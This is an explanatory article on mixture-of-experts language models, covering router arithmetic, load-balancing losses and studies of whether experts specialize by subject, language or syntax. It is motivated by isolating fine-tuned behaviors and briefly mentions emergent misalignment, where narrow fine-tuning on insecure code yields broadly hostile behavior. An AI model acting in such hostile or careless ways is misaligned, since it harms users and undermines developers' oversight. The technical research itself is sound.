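# Whether mixture-of-experts routing isolates behaviors by domain or meaning

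## How mixture-of-experts models work and what isolation would require

A mixture-of-experts language model is a neural network that predicts text using only a small part of itself for each word it processes. Most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each piece of text through a few of them. The open models DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 all work this way. This design lets developers add parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each word.

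If the router sent medical text to some experts and computer code to others, an unwanted behavior the model learned from code might stay inside the code experts, where an engineer could find it and switch it off without harming the rest of the model. Researchers disagree about whether routers sort text this way. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) contrast reports of experts that favor particular subjects with analyses that attribute routing mostly to word identity or syntax.

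### Tokens, layers and feed-forward networks

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and its layers update that vector one after another. The vector at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

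In each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, attention first lets tokens exchange information, so the hidden state of "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Deng (2026) points out in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that a token's hidden state already includes context by the time it reaches the feed-forward network.

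A feed-forward network is a short piece of arithmetic. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the form that many recent models use:

FFN(x) = W_down [ (W_up x) × act(W_gate x) ]

Here x is the hidden state and the three W's are matrices of learned weights. W_up and W_gate each turn the hidden state into a longer list of numbers. A fixed function, act, reduces some entries in one of the lists. The two lists are then multiplied entry by entry, and W_down converts the result back to the length of the hidden state. In Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the longer lists have 14,336. Each of the 14,336 entries in the middle is a neuron.

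A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network of a conventional ("dense") layer with N parallel ones and leaves attention unchanged. Each network, called an expert, has the form above and its own weights.

### From router scores to the layer's output

The router gives every expert a score for the token at hand:

s_i = w_i · x

The vector w_i is a list of learned weights for expert i, with one weight for each entry in the hidden state. The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching entry and adding up the products. In the basic design, the router consists only of these vectors. Mixtral's router has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights per layer, compared with roughly 176 million in each expert.

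A function known as the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(s_i) / [ exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_N) ]

Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest values and skips the rest. The layer's output is the hidden state plus a weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

y = x + sum over the chosen i of g_i × E_i(x)

E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is its weight in the sum. Models set g_i differently. OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses p_i as g_i, so the weights of the chosen experts add up to less than 1 (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). Mixtral applies the softmax to the chosen experts' scores only, so their weights add up to 1 (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*).

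A toy example of the full calculation uses four experts, k = 2, and a hidden state of two numbers, x = (1, 2).

| Expert | Router weights w_i | Score s_i | Softmax p_i | Weight g_i (Mixtral's rule) | Expert output E_i(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | not chosen | not computed |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.032 | not chosen | not computed |
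| 4 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 | (0, 2) |

The router selects experts 2 and 4. Their weighted outputs add up to 0.731 × (4, 0) + 0.269 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54), and adding the original hidden state gives the layer's output, (3.92, 2.54). Under OLMoE's rule, the weights would be 0.644 and 0.237, and the output would be (3.58, 2.47).

If the second entry of the hidden state falls from 2 to 1.4, expert 1 scores 0.6 and expert 4 scores 0.4, so expert 1 replaces expert 4 even though the router's weights have not changed. Attention and all the earlier layers produce the hidden state, so training that changes them can reroute a token without changing the router.

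Some models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the scores:

y = x + sum over all j of S_j(x) + sum over the chosen i of g_i × E_i(x)

The shared experts S_j are meant to learn what all text needs, leaving the routed experts free to specialize. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) uses one shared expert and 127 routed ones. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a shared expert while designing OLMoE, found that the model performed slightly worse with it, and left it out.

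### Keeping the experts busy

Left to itself, a router tends to use very few experts. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a test model without any balancing, every token in the first layer initially went to a single expert. A second expert later took some of the load, while the others sat nearly idle and took up memory. The usual remedy is an extra penalty during training, the load-balancing loss:

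L_balance = N × sum over i of ( f_i × P_i )

In this formula, f_i is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and P_i is the average softmax value that expert i receives over those tokens. With four experts and k = 2, a perfectly even spread gives each expert f_i = 0.5 and P_i = 0.25, so the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.125 = 2. If two experts took every token with a softmax value of 0.5 each, the loss would be 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4. Because f_i is based on a count, training cannot adjust it directly. Training instead reduces the loss by changing P_i, and the push to lower P_i is strongest for the busiest experts. OLMoE's training adds this loss, multiplied by 0.01, to the ordinary next-token prediction loss, along with a small term that keeps the scores from growing too large.

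DeepSeek (2024) instead balances load mainly by adjusting a bias b_i for each expert. The router passes each score separately through a sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and then adds b_i before the top-k choice. After each training step, the bias goes down a little for overloaded experts and up a little for underloaded ones. It affects only which experts are chosen, because the weights g_i still come from the scores before the bias is added. DeepSeek also keeps a very small balancing loss within each sequence as a safeguard. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), Kimi K3 also selects experts by sigmoid score plus bias, and its router maps 7,168 numbers to 896 scores.

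Both methods encourage even use of the experts, regardless of subject matter. An even split by topic would satisfy them as well as an even split by word type. However, Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the pressure towards even use can keep experts from specializing in particular kinds of data.

### Sizes, and the trouble with the word "expert"

Expert counts have grown about a hundredfold since Mixtral. The largest model in the table below is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July (Kimi, 2026). The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from a survey by Li (2026), *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

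| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Parameters in use per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | 13 billion | Jiang and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Li |
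| Kimi K3 | 896, plus 2 shared | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Kimi |

Having more, smaller experts allows finer sorting in principle. Mixtral's router can select any of 28 pairs of experts in each layer, while OLMoE's can select any of more than 4.4 billion sets of eight experts.

The word "expert" suggests more specialization than the design guarantees. Li traces the basic form to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues, in which a gating network blends several "local experts" that each fit a different region of the input. These regions are mathematical and don't have to match school subjects. In a standard model, nobody assigns topics to the experts, and their roles emerge from the pressures to predict the next token and to share the load. Deng warns that those roles can overlap and need not match labels such as "Python" or "history". Li calls the "mathematical expert" an intuitive story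 and finds that routing often reflects a mixture of word form, syntax, position and language.

People consult a human expert about a whole problem, but a mixture-of-experts model selects experts separately for every token in every layer. Expert 7 in one layer has no connection with expert 7 in the next. Mixtral selects two experts for each token in each of its 32 layers, and the following token may take a different path. If a model has anything like a medical specialist, it is more likely a loose group of experts spread over many layers than a single expert.

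### Measuring an expert's preference

It proves little that an expert processes a lot of medical text, since it may process a lot of everything. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) makes the point that one can call an expert specialized only relative to the base rate of its layer. The routing preference ratio builds that comparison in:

ratio = p(expert | domain) / p(expert)

A domain is a broad subject or source of text, such as code, medicine or French. An expert's preference for a domain can be measured as the share of the domain's tokens that reach the expert, divided by the share of all tokens that do. A ratio of 1 means no preference.

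Dividing the domain's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, p(domain | expert) / p(domain), gives the same number. By Bayes' rule, both versions equal p(expert and domain) / [p(expert) × p(domain)], as long as all the probabilities come from the same pool of text.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens, of which 100,000 are medical. One expert in an OLMoE-sized layer receives 125,000 of these tokens, including 30,000 medical ones. It gets 30% of the medical tokens and 12.5% of all tokens, a ratio of 2.4. Dividing the medical share of the expert's tokens (24%) by the medical share of the pool (10%) gives the same ratio.

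That would count as a clear preference, but 76% of the tokens the expert processes have nothing to do with medicine, and 70% of medical tokens never reach it. The ratio can be even more misleading for rare domains. If a domain makes up 1% of the text, an expert with a ratio of 10 still gets 90% of its tokens from other domains.

Published measures are similar to this ratio. Muennighoff and colleagues report only the numerator, the share of a domain's tokens that reach an expert, and compare it with the 12.5% that uniform routing would give. This comparison works well if all experts are about equally busy, but an expert that received 25% of all text would look specialized in every domain. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) starts from the same numerator and then lowers the score of experts that mostly process common words. Zhou and colleagues use the version from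 the expert's side but count neurons instead of tokens. They divide a domain's share of the specialized neurons inside one expert by the domain's share of specialized neurons in the whole layer.

### Fine-tuning, domains and dispositions

Developers first train a model on a varied body of text, which for OLMoE was more than 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE on about 608,000 instructions paired with good answers, then on 60,800 examples that mark one answer as better than another.

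The instruction stage alone raised OLMoE's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 3.0 to 40.5. It also raised the score from 59.7 to 84.1 on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests but still answers harmless ones that resemble them. Math is a domain that readers can usually recognize from the text alone, while appropriate refusal is a disposition, a tendency that appears across many topics. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse "a wide range of content", and a request that calls for refusal may concern chemistry, money or software.

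The difference matters because a disposition, such as carelessness, can appear in any domain. When asked about a drug dose, a careful model and a careless one receive the same tokens, and both produce medical text. A router that sorted perfectly by domain would send both answers through the medical experts and send careless financial advice elsewhere. Isolating domains therefore does not guarantee isolating dispositions. But if the hidden state carried a clear signal for "this request is harmful", a router could in principle respond to it as readily as to any other signal. The question is practical because fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples, such as insecure code, sometimes produces broadly hostile behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

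### Three conditions for isolation

A behavior from fine-tuning is isolated if it is learned in a limited set of experts, depends on them and appears only through them. For a behavior that belongs to a domain, this requires three things:

1. The domain's tokens reach their own experts, and few other tokens do.
2. Training on the domain changes those experts and nothing else.
3. The behavior depends on those experts and on nothing shared.

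Routing statistics can test the first condition, but a high preference ratio is not enough to meet it. The set must receive nearly all of the domain's routed traffic and get nearly all of its own traffic from that domain. The medical expert in the example above meets neither requirement.

Top-k routing automatically meets part of the second condition because, as Li notes, a token sends no training signal to the experts it skips. The signal does reach the router and everything the token uses, including the shared parameters: attention, the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back, normalization, and any shared experts. In gpt-oss-120b, a token uses 5.1 billion parameters, and by OpenAI's component counts about 1.5 billion of those, or 30%, are used by every token. The shared portion is much smaller across the whole model, where attention and embeddings hold 2.1 billion of 117 billion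 parameters, less than 2%.

An engineer can meet the second condition by freezing every weight outside the chosen experts, but this does nothing to meet the first. If three quarters of the tokens routed to an expert come from other domains, those tokens now pass through altered weights too.

No transformer could meet the third condition literally, because every token passes through attention. A workable version applies only to the changes made by fine-tuning: restoring the chosen experts' original weights should remove the new behavior, while restoring only the shared parts' original weights should leave it in place. If the shared parts were frozen during training, the model passes the second half of this test automatically, because those weights never changed. Freezing them does not confine the effects, however. An altered expert adds its output to the hidden state, which later layers process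 with their own routers and experts, and attention carries the effects to other tokens in the same text, whatever their subject.

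## What the router responds to

The router's only input is a token's hidden state, and it scores each expert by taking the dot product of that state with fixed weights. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state therefore get nearly the same scores and go to the same experts, unless two experts are almost tied. A domain can have its own experts only if its tokens' hidden states differ enough from those of other tokens for the router to separate them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, conclude that specialization comes from how a model arranges its hidden states, not from the routing mechanism itself.

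### How far apart two tokens' scores can be

If the router's weight vectors are the rows of a matrix P, then Ph is the list of scores for hidden state h. The first proposition of Wang and colleagues sets an upper limit on how much the scores of two tokens can differ:

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P Π‖ × ‖Π (h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P (I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

The double bars around a vector mean its length, and around a matrix they mean the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of the hidden states, and I − Π keeps the rest. The first term on the right is the distance between the two tokens along the main directions, multiplied by the router's greatest stretch there. The second term covers the remaining directions. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, 1,200 of the 2,048 directions captured nearly all of the distance between tokens, so the second term adds little.

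A router with two experts, k = 1, and weight vectors w₁ = (3, 0) and w₂ = (−1, 0) illustrates the limit. There are only two directions, so Π can keep both and the second term is zero. The router stretches an input by a factor of at most √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16.

| Token | Hidden state | Scores | Chosen expert | Hidden-state distance from A | Score distance from A | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
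| A | (1, 0.2) | 3, −1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| B | (0.9, 0.3) | 2.7, −0.9 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| C | (1, 5) | 3, −1 | 1 | 4.8 | 0 | 15.2 |
| D | (−1, 0.2) | −3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

B is close to A, so it must get similar scores. C is further from A than D is, but it gets the same scores as A because this router gives no weight to the second entry.

A router can give the same scores to different hidden states. Mixtral's router turns 4,096 numbers into 8 scores, so a hidden state can move in at least 4,088 independent directions without changing any score. Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web passages in the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states had anything from similar to very different scores. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient"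 to explain similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

The proposition only limits differences in scores, and a small difference can still change which expert comes last among the chosen k. On 50,000 tokens of math text, keeping only the 1,200 main directions rarely changed a token's highest-scoring expert, but it changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens.

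The pattern also holds for whole texts. Among 100 web texts and 100 math texts, those with more similar average hidden states used more similar sets of experts, and pairs of one web text and one math text tended to have the least similar hidden states. A simple explanation for domain preferences is that the router can send math and ordinary prose to different experts when their hidden states differ.

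*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows mathematically that, during training, each token sent to expert i changes the router's weight vector for that expert, w_i, by a multiple of the token's hidden state. The expert's input weights, W_gate and W_up, change along the same direction. Over time, w_i becomes a weighted sum of the hidden states the expert has processed.

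To test how well similarity to past tokens explains routing, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router in a 1-billion-parameter model with a running average of each expert's past hidden states. They sent each token to the experts whose averages were closest in direction to the token's own hidden state. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. Much of what a router learns is therefore which experts have handled similar tokens before, and subject matter affects routing only as far as it shapes the hidden state.

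### Word identity, context and depth

A token starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, and attention adds context layer by layer. This suggests that early routers respond mostly to token identity and later ones increasingly to context.

Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a coding text and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical text gave a similar result. These are single examples, but Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which picks 8 of 256 experts in each of 40 layers, write 851 versions of a sorting program from one prompt, then compared the experts used at matching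 positions across versions.

The measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two tokens share divided by the number of distinct experts they use between them. Two sets of eight experts with four in common score 4/12, or 0.33. Choosing experts at random would give about 0.016. The figures below are for versions that compile to different machine instructions.

| Layer (counting from 0) | Same token | Different tokens |
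|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 26 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

Two occurrences of the same token share roughly 6.6 of their 8 experts in the first layer and 4.6 in layer 38. Two different tokens share about 1.5 experts in the first layer and 2.9 in layer 14, where the common context has the greatest effect.

Hayashi and colleagues describe context as dominant in the middle layers. This seems too strong, since routing in those layers is still about twice as similar for identical tokens as for different ones. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effects of token and context, because identical tokens at matching positions usually have similar surroundings. The study covers only one model and one programming task.

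Other tests hold the word fixed and change the context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that 86% of the experts used for "bank" differed between river and finance contexts in a model with 1,024 experts per layer. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the same tokens used different neurons in different domains. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) found that the experts a Qwen model used when producing its end-of-answer marker still distinguished ten math problems, with less than 5% leakage between them. These results conflict with the claim that routing ignores context, which was made for the early open model OpenMoE. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE had too little training.

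### Load balancing and shared directions

Context can carry information about the domain, but the router need not use it. Wang and colleagues argue in their second proposition that load balancing trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. They write each hidden state as

h_i = μ + ξ_i

where μ is the part all the tokens share and ξ_i is the part specific to token i. The individual parts average out to zero. Instead of the usual balancing loss, the proof uses a simplified one, the squared distance between the average softmax values and a perfectly even split over E experts.

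When scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and each expert's value is about 1/E plus 1/E times the gap between its score and the average score. Averaging over the batch cancels the ξ_i, which leaves

L ≈ (1/E²) × ‖Pμ − average(Pμ)‖²

The loss is lowest when all the entries of Pμ are equal. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it does not affect which experts the router selects.

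Suppose half the tokens in a batch have the hidden state (1, 4) and half have (−1, 4), so the mean is μ = (0, 4). With router vectors w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (−1, −1), the two groups get scores of (5, −5) and (3, −3), and expert 1 gets every token. If w₂ is changed to (−1, 1), the scores become (5, 3) and (3, 5), and each expert gets half the tokens. The shared 4 now raises both scores equally, so the choice of expert depends only on the first entry.

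The component that tokens share, μ, depends on the batch. In a batch of only code, μ includes whatever marks the text as code, so balancing pushes the router away from using the signal that could send code to its own experts. In a batch that mixes code with novels and legal text, that signal varies from token to token, so it is part of ξ_i and the router can use it.

The evidence from trained models is consistent with the proposition but does not prove it. Wang and colleagues found that the routers of gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek V2 Lite, which were trained with a balancing loss, respond weakly to the main shared direction. They did not find this in Moonlight 16B and Trinity Mini, which balance load with biases. A bias can directly cancel a constant preference for an expert, so the router's weights don't have to change as much. But Moonlight and Trinity Mini were also trained with a different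 algorithm, Muon instead of AdamW, which could explain some of the difference.

Ahrac and colleagues ran a closer comparison, training two models from the same starting weights. With biases, the average cosine similarity between the router's weight vectors was 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the three layers they examined. With a balancing loss and a small additional loss that restrains the scores, it was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57. They note that the balancing loss changes every expert's vector on every token, even if the expert doesn't process that token, so some of the same average is added to all the vectors. They interpret the higher similarity as a loss of specialization, but similarity alone can't prove that, because a component common to all the vectors adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change which experts are chosen.

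The usual balancing loss does not guarantee balance. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives an example with six tokens, two experts and k = 1. The router gives expert 1 a softmax value of 1 for two tokens and favors expert 2 by 0.6 to 0.4 for the other four. Expert 2 gets twice as many tokens, but expert 1 has the higher average softmax value, 0.6 against 0.4. The loss is 2 × (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.93, which is lower than the 1.0 for an even split.

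Similarly, in the Olmo team's own training with a balancing weight of 0.05, the loss fell while the load became less even. Restarting from step 17,000 with a tenth of that weight kept the imbalance from rising. Balancing over more tokens does not remove this flaw, but it changes what the router can learn about domains.

### Balancing over small and large batches

A training step for a large model uses a global batch of hundreds of text sequences, which many processors share. Each processor works on a micro-batch of a few sequences, often from a single domain. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, noticed that most open training software calculated the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results:

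L_micro = average over micro-batches j of [ N × sum over i of ( f_i,j × P_i,j ) ]

If a micro-batch contains only code, this loss pushes the router to spread code over all the experts. Replacing f_i,j with f_i, the fraction of tokens that expert i receives across the whole global batch, lets an expert take a large share of the code as long as it takes less of something else. This requires the processors to exchange only one count per expert.

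With micro-batch balancing, almost all the experts handled similar shares of English literature, and none handled more than 0.15 of the code or math. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on math. Several Chinese-language domains shared many experts, and these hardly overlapped with the experts used for code. These figures are only the numerator of the preference ratio, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the specialization more rigorously.

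Balancing over more sequences also improved predictions. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 8.167 when balancing covered 4 sequences to 8.038 when it covered 512. With bias-based balancing, the wider scope lowered perplexity from 8.521 to 8.080. Halving the usual weight of the micro-batch loss had less effect, leaving perplexity at 8.154.

A larger batch contains more tokens and more varied ones, so Qiu and colleagues tested the two separately. They calculated the expert counts from a random sample of the global batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full global batch, which suggests that variety is the main cause.

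The timing of global balancing also mattered. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, perplexity ended at 7.383 with micro-batch balancing and 7.199 with global balancing. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing after 10,000 steps recovered only part of that benefit, with perplexity ending at 7.283. Many routing choices seem to become fixed early in training.

The size of the improvement varies between studies. *Function Over Form* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compared balancing on each device with balancing across devices. Perplexity fell only from 8.4650 to 8.4604 in the paper's 4.8-billion-parameter model, though scores rose on all six benchmarks.

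### A testbed with known domains

*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) uses a small setting with an agreed list of domains and a correct routing to compare against, both of which ordinary training data lacks. The data is equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The model has a single layer with 32 experts and uses four for each token, so every language can have four experts to itself.

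They first built a reference router that assigns tokens by language, using data chosen to make separation by domain easy. Applying it to every token still worked worse than learned routing, because digits, punctuation and names occur in all eight languages. The best results came from assigning by language only about half the tokens, those a classifier could place most confidently without seeing the context, and letting the model route the rest. This version beat every learned router they tried.

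To measure how close a learned router comes to the reference, Falke and colleagues define routing purity:

purity = average over experts of (tokens from the expert's most common language / all tokens the expert receives)

The purity calculation includes only the language-specific tokens. Purity is 1 if each expert serves one language, and about 1/8 if each receives an even mix. The study compared purity with how evenly the model used its experts in 98 training setups, which varied the balancing method, its strength, and the number of sequences it covered, from 1 to 64.

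When balancing covered only one sequence, any gain in purity made expert use less even. Covering more sequences reduced this trade-off, and with enough of them all four balancing methods did well. Capping the number of tokens each expert could accept, and skipping the rest, removed the benefit by limiting purity.

The test is limited as evidence about domains because the eight languages have different scripts and different tokens, so a router that responded only to word identity could reach high purity. Falke and colleagues also trained models 35 times larger on ordinary data. These models predicted better when balancing covered more sequences, especially on math and scientific papers. Purity could not be measured in them, so their results confirm the benefit to prediction but not the specialization.

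Developers have since adopted broader load balancing. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the global batch and DeepSeek-V3 uses biases, whereas OpenMoE balanced within micro-batches. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a switch to global balancing specifically to promote specialization. A finding that one model's experts don't specialize by domain may therefore reflect how its developers balanced the load, and may not apply to a newer model.

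### Why routing patterns are hard to interpret

Even where routing varies with content, it may not follow the categories a person would choose. Wang and colleagues compared the experts activated by 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition math problems. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of use. These sets overlapped by only about 60% when different models solved the same problem, no more than when the same model solved different problems. They overlapped much more when one model solved the same problem repeatedly.

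The way a model writes thus affected routing about as much as the problem it was solving did. But every text in the comparison was competition math, so the result only covers differences within one domain. It doesn't show whether math uses different experts from, say, law.

Routing can also change once a model starts to answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini pairs of closely matched requests, such as for a plain explanation and a mathematical explanation of the same concept. Within each pair, the prompts used nearly the same experts. During the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. The prompt routing did not indicate which pairs would diverge.

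Routing during the prompt is more informative across a wider range of requests. In *ELDR*, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied routing in Qwen3, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 models to find ways to run them faster. The correlation between expert use in a request's prompt and in its answer averaged 0.69, compared with 0.18 when they paired prompts with answers to other requests. Their requests included code, math, medicine, law and several languages, while Wang's pairs were designed to be similar. Prompt routing seems to reveal the broad kind of request but not finer differences in how the model will answer. Careful and careless answers to the same medical question differ in this finer way, so researchers looking for the experts behind carelessness have to record routing during the answer.

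In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated almost identical experts. Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their use on one handwritten paragraph. On prompts about four unrelated topics, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10%. The error rose substantially when the text included answers, so the removed experts did matter once generation began.

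They suspect this comes from the fixed way gpt-oss begins its reasoning. Near the end of the network, the hidden states may already reflect that standard opening more than the prompt. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning first, did not show it. In other models, they could produce it only by repeating the input several times, which strengthened the direction that the input's hidden states shared.

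## Evidence that experts sort by token and syntax

When researchers first examined the tokens routed to individual experts, they mostly found groupings by token type, such as verbs or punctuation, and little sign of grouping by subject. The best-known of these studies date from 2022 to 2024, and later work has weakened some of their conclusions.

### Experts for punctuation, verbs and names

In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022) passed a batch of text through a 4.1-billion-parameter Google model and inspected by hand where each token went. The model had an older design, with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, each containing six mixture-of-experts layers of 32 experts. During training, numbered placeholders replaced stretches of the input, and the decoder had to supply the missing words.

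In the encoder, one expert received mostly verbs ("died", "falling", "identified"), another mostly proper names and another mostly punctuation. Others received articles and conjunctions, numbers, or words for color and position. At least one expert in every layer specialized in the placeholders. Zoph and colleagues selected these as notable cases, and many other experts showed no clear pattern.

Their figures cover only the placeholders. They calculated the entropy of the routing:

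H = − sum over i of ( p_i × ln p_i )

Here p_i is the share of placeholders that goes to expert i. H is 0 if one expert gets them all and ln 32 ≈ 3.47 if all 32 experts get equal shares. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally busy experts that would produce the same value. H was between 1.2 and 2.2 in the encoder's layers, equivalent to about 3 to 9 experts. In every decoder layer it was 3.4, equivalent to 30 experts. The decoder's experts showed no meaningful preference for other kinds of words either.

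Zoph and colleagues suspect that the training task caused this difference. The balancing loss worked on groups of 2,048 tokens in the encoder but only 456 in the decoder, and placeholders made up more of the decoder's text. A router has fewer differences to sort by when the group is small and its tokens are similar. The decoder result may not apply to most current language models, which consist only of a decoder but train on ordinary text.

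### Languages

A multilingual version of the same model sent English, French, Japanese and Chinese tokens to the same encoder experts. One expert, for example, handled both "for" and the French "pour". Zoph and colleagues attribute this to balancing load within small groups of two to four text sequences, which contained few languages. Balancing over the whole batch usually made the load less even and the model worse in their tests, though Qiu and colleagues later got better predictions with it.

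Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, did find language preferences. Their main model, OpenMoE-8B, has 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and picks two per token. On translated TED talks in 12 languages, the router favored experts 5 and 16 for both Simplified and Traditional Chinese, and expert 14 for both Japanese and Korean. The talks had the same content in every language, so topic can't explain the difference. Vocabulary might, since different languages mostly use different tokens, as Xue and colleagues point out. But written Japanese and Korean have few tokens in common, so their shared expert suggests that the router responded to something more general than token identity.

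Newer models show a similar pattern in their middle layers. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared how Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE route parallel texts, and found that different languages share experts in those layers. Models also performed better in languages whose routing was closer to English routing. A sentence and its translation share grammar and meaning but few tokens, so routing that depended only on token identity would not send them to the same experts.

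### Subjects in Mixtral and OpenMoE

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialize by subject, using the Pile, a large collection of text divided by source. In the first, middle and last layers, they counted how often the router picked each of the eight experts as one of the two that process a token. The distributions were very similar for scientific papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated math problems, had a slightly different distribution, mainly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the problems are artificial and use a narrow range of language.

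They colored each token by its first-choice expert in a few samples of code, math and English, and saw clearer patterns. Indentation tokens in Python code always went to the same experts, and the pieces of a longer word such as "Question" often shared an expert. The choice of expert seemed to follow syntax more than subject, especially in the first and last layers.

They also measured how often two neighboring tokens used the same expert. The table gives the lowest and highest values among eight Pile subsets.

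| | Same first choice | At least one expert in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | 46% |
| First layer | 13.6–14.9% | 44.9–49.9% |
| Middle layer | 23.6–28.4% | 61.6–67.0% |
| Last layer | 19.7–26.3% | 44.5–53.6% |

In the middle layer, neighboring tokens had the same first-choice expert about twice as often as expected by chance. This is hard to explain by token identity alone, because neighboring tokens are usually different. It also can't be explained by some experts being used more across a whole subset, because each subset's tokens were spread nearly evenly across all eight experts. The cause could be a phrase, or a topic narrower than "biology" that lasts for a paragraph.

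Xue and colleagues got a similar result for subjects in OpenMoE. Tokens from different parts of RedPajama, another mixed collection, spread almost evenly over the experts, though expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books. The experts also didn't specialize significantly by programming language in a test of four languages, which ranged from the common Java and Python to the obscure BlitzMax. Math stood out in a set of chatbot conversations, and Xue and colleagues attribute this to its special symbols.

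In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained models whose routers choose experts once for a whole passage instead of separately for each token. They found only weak specialization by topic and none by language, which suggests that token-by-token routing is not the only reason topic specialization is weak. Perplexity on multilingual Wikipedia was also worse, at 10.667 against 9.907 with token-by-token routing. These models had four experts per layer and at most 295 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

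### The same token, the same experts

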